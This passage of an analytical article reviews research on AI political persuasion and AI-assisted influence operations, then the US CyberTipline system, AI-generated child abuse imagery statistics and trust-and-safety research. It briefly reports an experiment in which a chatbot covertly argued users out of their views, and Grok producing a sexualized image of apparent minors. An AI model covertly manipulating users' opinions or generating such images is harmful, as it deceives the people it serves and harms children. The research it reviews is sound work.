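Later evidence supports both of them. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports on an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Even strong partisans shifted. The overall shift is larger than political ads usually achieve, but much smaller than the 12.9 points in the study of British policy issues. The two studies differ in other ways, so the choice of topic may not explain the whole gap. A 4-point shift leaves most people supporting the same candidate as before. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across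 Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads.

Written messages are closer to propaganda articles than conversations are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also tested single written messages against conversations with the same models. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive, which implies that its written messages moved opinion by about 7 points. The same calculation gives about 7 points for the newer GPT-4.5. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies moved views by almost 10 points. One of the policies was allowing colleges to pay student athletes, on which few people are likely to have firm opinions.

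The messages in that experiment were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels. This result is discouraging for labeling AI-generated content, one of the defenses that Goldstein and his co-authors wanted researchers to explore.

These studies show that written messages can still move people's stated views, but they don't confirm that better models write more persuasive propaganda. GPT-4.5 did no better than GPT-4o in writing, and neither result is comparable with GPT-3's 19.1 points, because that figure counts people who agreed with a claim rather than how far views moved along a scale. Repeating the 2021 survey with articles by a 2026 model would be the obvious test.

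### Whether writing or distribution limits propagandists

The two sides partly agree about distribution. Stafford doubts that the effort of writing low-quality text ever held propaganda back, and he expects more harm from false identities and communities. Goldstein and his co-authors call for better ways to detect fake accounts and other infrastructure used to spread propaganda, which work regardless of who wrote the text. They disagree about how much it matters that writing now takes less effort.

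*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) modeled the cost of social media posts using reported wages at Russian operations. If an editor can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one, a model saves money once more than a quarter of its drafts are usable. A highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. But Musser stresses that an operation also has to maintain fake accounts and find channels for its content, which may cost more than the writing. If writing is a fifth of the budget, a 70% saving on it cuts the total by only 14%.

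Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the propaganda site DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles per day after it began using AI as in its more active period before. They could not rule out that something else, such as extra staff, had changed at the same time.

They also concluded that the site covered a broader range of topics. One of their measures is a poor fit for this, because it averages a score for how many topics each article mixes. A site with a thousand articles, each on a single different subject, would score zero. Better evidence is that the site began to draw on mainstream outlets, whose stories the AI could rewrite with the slant the propagandists wanted.

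Wack and colleagues think most of these articles served mainly to make the site look like a real news outlet, so that it could launder a small number of invented stories. Most were probably not meant to persuade anyone. One invented story claimed that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it, but that reach does not show how many people believed it. Because the articles were part of how this campaign distributed its stories, the choice between writing and distribution is less clear-cut than either side suggests.

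AI text doesn't always hide an operation well. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in a pro-Russian campaign. They found traces of the instructions given to the model on 50 of the sites. One published article still included a checklist of instructions, such as to condemn President Emmanuel Macron and write positively about Vladimir Putin. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article. Goldstein and his co-authors had expected varied wording to make AI propaganda harder to detect, but this only works if the propagandists take some care.

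Other recent campaigns worked hard to look real but got little attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel with a website full of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that made Russia look good. OpenAI concluded that the campaign probably reached relatively small audiences.

Another Russian operation used ChatGPT to help run a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. In 2021, Grossman and her co-authors had expected language models to let states avoid the risk of hiring people in the countries they target. These operatives still hired local people, even though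 they had a far better model than GPT-3.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. This is some evidence that propaganda is hard to distribute, but OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

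Tadepalli also points to the 2026 US midterm elections, in which Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. A more useful figure comes from a campaign that had AI chatbots text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. At that rate, 1,700 of every 100,000 people texted would reply, and a chatbot that persuaded a fifth of them would change 340 people's minds.

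Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test of persuasion outside a survey, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

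Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. The same reasoning applies to the GPT-3 study, where the researchers showed every reader an article. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that repetition makes the 2021 estimate a lower bound, but doesn't refute it. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to persuade, while a propagandist can publish on the same subject every day.

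Reaching people costs money even when the writing is nearly free. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore accounted for both getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, they estimated that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures are for a campaign that can contact voters openly and doesn't need to hide who is paying.

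## Child safety, AI-generated abuse images and the trust and safety field

Grossman later warned about the volume of AI-generated content rather than its persuasiveness. In April 2024, she and her colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory said that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the US system for reporting such material, which was already struggling with real images. Researchers use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, because the older term "child pornography" implies a consent that children cannot give. Under US federal law, CSAM includes sexually explicit computer-generated images that look just like a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable child.

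### How a report reaches the police

The CyberTipline is the US system for reporting online child exploitation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the government, has run it since 1998. The public can use it, but nearly all reports come from online platforms.

Federal law requires US platforms to report CSAM they know about, but not to look for it. The Fourth Amendment generally bars the government from searching people's files without a warrant. If the law forced platforms to search, they would be acting as government agents, and courts could throw out the evidence. Many platforms search anyway because they don't want the material on their services. They often compare each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a list of hashes of known CSAM.

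NCMEC staff try to locate the suspect or the child and then pass the report on. If they can trace it to a part of the United States, it usually goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which investigate it, hand it to local police or close it. Other US reports go to federal agencies. But more than nine in ten reports in 2023 related to another country, because American platforms have users worldwide.

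*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Grossman (lead author), Pfefferkorn and colleagues, examines where this process breaks down. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defense attorneys, and staff at platforms and NCMEC. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which 908,762 went to the task forces. Estimates of the share of task force reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

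It is hard to say whether this is too low, since nobody knows how many reports would lead to an abuser if police investigated them all. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images.

### Why officers cannot tell which reports matter

People in the field already knew that police had too many reports. On *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, an episode of the podcast Moderated Content released with the study, Grossman said the study's contribution was to highlight a related problem, which is that officers can't tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each show one person uploading one image, with nothing in either to indicate that only one would lead to someone who is abusing children.

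Part of the cause is missing detail. Most fields on the reporting form are optional, and many platforms don't know which ones the police need. One platform at first supplied only the internet addresses from which users had logged in, which are less useful than the address from which someone uploaded the file. Platforms also often fail to tick the box for a suspected meme, which is an illegal image shared as a joke or in outrage. An officer may then get a search warrant only to find that the image was a meme.

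The law also encourages platforms to report borderline material. A platform can be fined $300,000 for failing to report CSAM but faces no penalty for reporting too much. If a 22-year-old in an explicit image could pass for 17, the safe choice for the platform is to report it. Police complained about receiving images of obvious adults. One platform kept reporting a meme after NCMEC said it did not consider the image CSAM.

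Court rulings also slow the handling of reports. NCMEC and the police may open a reported file without a warrant if someone at the platform has already viewed it, but appeals courts ruled in 2016 and 2021 that they otherwise need one. In 2023, 40% of the actionable reports with attachments sent to task forces had no file that the platform had marked as viewed or publicly available. Having platform staff view every file would help the police but expose the staff to more abuse images.

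NCMEC could tell platforms how to write better reports, but it is wary of putting that guidance in writing, possibly because a court might then treat the platforms as government agents. This makes it harder to fix the lack of detail in the reports.

The interviews are better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common each one is. The platforms that agreed to be interviewed also already made some effort to find CSAM. Telegram submitted no reports in 2023, though one interviewee said offenders tell young children to download it.

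### Recommendations and the REPORT Act

Grossman's main advice to platforms on the podcast was to give the "who, what, where, when" of each incident: details of the offender or victim, the file itself, the address from which someone uploaded it, and the time, including the time zone. She and her co-authors also asked platforms to tick the "viewed" box only if a person had looked at that exact file.

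They wanted Congress to give NCMEC more money for engineers, whom technology companies often hire away. NCMEC had commissioned software to check whether an address in a report was also active on file-sharing sites known for CSAM, which would help police spot dangerous offenders. Years after the software was finished, NCMEC still hadn't connected it to the CyberTipline.

Another recommendation was for platforms to keep reported material for at least 180 days instead of 90, so that it would still be available when investigators asked for it. The REPORT Act, which became law in 2024, extended the period to a year and allows platforms to keep material longer to combat child exploitation. In *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Pfefferkorn (2024) counts this among several recommendations that were met within 100 days, but says the researchers claim no credit. Most of the changes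 had been under way for some time, and the Senate had already passed the bill when the study appeared.

The Act also requires platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, enticement reports rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. These are serious crimes, but the law has also given police more reports to sort.

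The quality of reports may have improved. NCMEC considered 49% of reports actionable in 2022. In 2025 it judged that 18.8 million reports contained enough information to refer to law enforcement and classed 4.5 million as informational, so about 81% were useful. These figures total more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so NCMEC must have counted some twice. Part of the improvement may come from a change that lets platforms report copies of a meme in one batch.

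### The forecast of a flood

In the 2024 study, the authors warned that AI services "threaten to flood the CyberTipline" with millions of new images. Hash matching works because people repeatedly share the same images, but a newly generated image matches nothing on the list of known images. NCMEC had recently received a million reports in one day, and coped only because most were copies of one meme that software could group together. The authors thought NCMEC's existing technology could not manage a million different AI images.

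On the podcast, Grossman said the fear was that AI would create "many new, unique pieces of CSAM", making it harder to find the reports that could lead to a child's rescue. She added that some AI-related reports were urgent, such as those about people making images of a child they had access to. Stamos, also a co-author, predicted that within five years most CSAM would be AI-generated.

In May 2025, Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu published a follow-up. It drew on 52 interviews, documents from four public school districts and a coding of state laws, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Frontline platform staff believed AI-generated CSAM was still rare on their services.

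This is a useful but limited check on the forecast. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) lists only eight platform employees among its 52 interviewees, and the interviews ended in February 2025. The study found that platforms did not systematically try to work out whether the CSAM they reported was AI-generated, which left that job to NCMEC and the police. Staff who don't routinely check could easily underestimate how much AI-generated CSAM there is. However, Pfefferkorn wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that platforms were generally confident they could detect it.

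The researchers also studied "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Some students have used them on classmates. Most schools did not seem to discuss these apps with students, and some handled incidents badly. Teachers must usually report sexual abuse, but in many states it was unclear whether this duty covered a fake image that the child shown had no part in making. The researchers could not establish how common these incidents were. They interviewed one teacher and no school leaders, so their evidence about what schools do comes mostly from outsiders and from districts where an incident had already made the news.

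Most of the new state laws the researchers studied did not address cases where the offender is also a child. Some of the legislators and aides they interviewed admitted they had not really had child offenders in mind. Pfefferkorn argues that counseling and education should usually come before punishment, though some interviewees favored prosecution.

Legal risk also discouraged AI companies from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, because a successful test would create illegal material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the Stanford proposal for Congress to protect companies from prosecution for such tests. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, goes further and calls for a legal duty to evaluate models before release in *‘Dangerous’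 AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*.

### What the 2025 figures count

NCMEC's figures seem at first to confirm the forecast. It received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* describes an earlier count, of 440,000 in the first half of 2025, as a number of AI-generated images. But an AI-related report need not involve one, as the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* makes clear:

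| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 (rounded down) |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users applying an AI tool to an existing CSAM file | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
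| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Amazon scanned data meant for training its AI models and reported files that seemed to match known child sexual abuse material. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a company spokesperson added that the scan was deliberately over-inclusive and produced many false positives.

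Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC's form has a single box for "Generative AI", which a company might tick for a generated image, a prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in training data. Amazon's reports left out even the files and their hashes. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed to act on them.

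Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM goes too far, given the full-year breakdown. Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the 2024 total, even though that total may include some of Amazon's reports. Reports about the misuse of AI therefore rose greatly, but they don't show how many new images people made, since someone who uploads an old abuse image to an AI tool may get nothing back.

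About 182,000 of the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025, less than 1% of the total, involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. NCMEC has identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would equal about 1% of the 14.6 million files its staff labeled that year. By this measure, AI-generated material had not flooded the CyberTipline by the end of 2025, though NCMEC can count only the AI images it recognizes.

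Platforms labeled far fewer files as AI-generated, just over 11,000 in the same three years, or about one for every 14 that NCMEC identified. This strongly supports the finding by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu that platforms leave the labeling to others.

The figures also cast doubt on Stamos's claim that the whole system depends on the same few hundred thousand images circulating over and over. NCMEC counted 13.9 million unique images in 2025, or about 38,000 a day, although some may be slightly altered copies. NCMEC therefore already handles far more new material than he suggested, though a million new images in a day would still be 26 times the usual number.

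The IWF's figures avoid the problem with training data because its analysts look at the images themselves. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that they found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. AI material was still a comparatively small part of the IWF's caseload, but its analysts often recognize an image as AI-generated only because they know the victim, so they probably miss some.

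The view that such material was rare on mainstream services may be out of date. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reports that Grok, an AI model on the social network X, produced a sexualized image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Grok produced the image in December 2025, ten months after Grossman and her co-authors finished their interviews.

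### Trust and safety as an academic field

Companies use the term "trust and safety" for the work of preventing and handling abuse on their services, and academics use it for the study of that work. Grossman helped build the academic field as a co-editor of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, which the Observatory published. She also taught Stanford students open source investigation, which uses publicly available evidence to find out, for example, who runs a network of accounts.

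The Observatory, not Grossman personally, ran an annual research conference and a consortium that shares teaching materials. During the cuts of 2024, Stanford said the journal, the conference and the consortium would continue. Grossman stopped teaching at Stanford when she left for Arizona State.

Grossman used methods typical of the field in a study with Olivia Borge, Victoria Cosgrove and three others, published in the journal she co-edited. The researchers ran suicide-related searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in English and Spanish, then checked whether the results were harmful or included a suicide prevention hotline. Hotline information appeared for 53% of the English searches but only 13% of the Spanish ones. Google showed it for 55% of searches, Bing for 35% and DuckDuckGo for 10%.

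Bing and DuckDuckGo also returned harmful content more often than Google, especially when a search named a specific method of suicide. The researchers measured what people would see but not how it affected them. A search company can still start showing a hotline number to Spanish speakers as often as to English speakers without knowing the number's exact effect.
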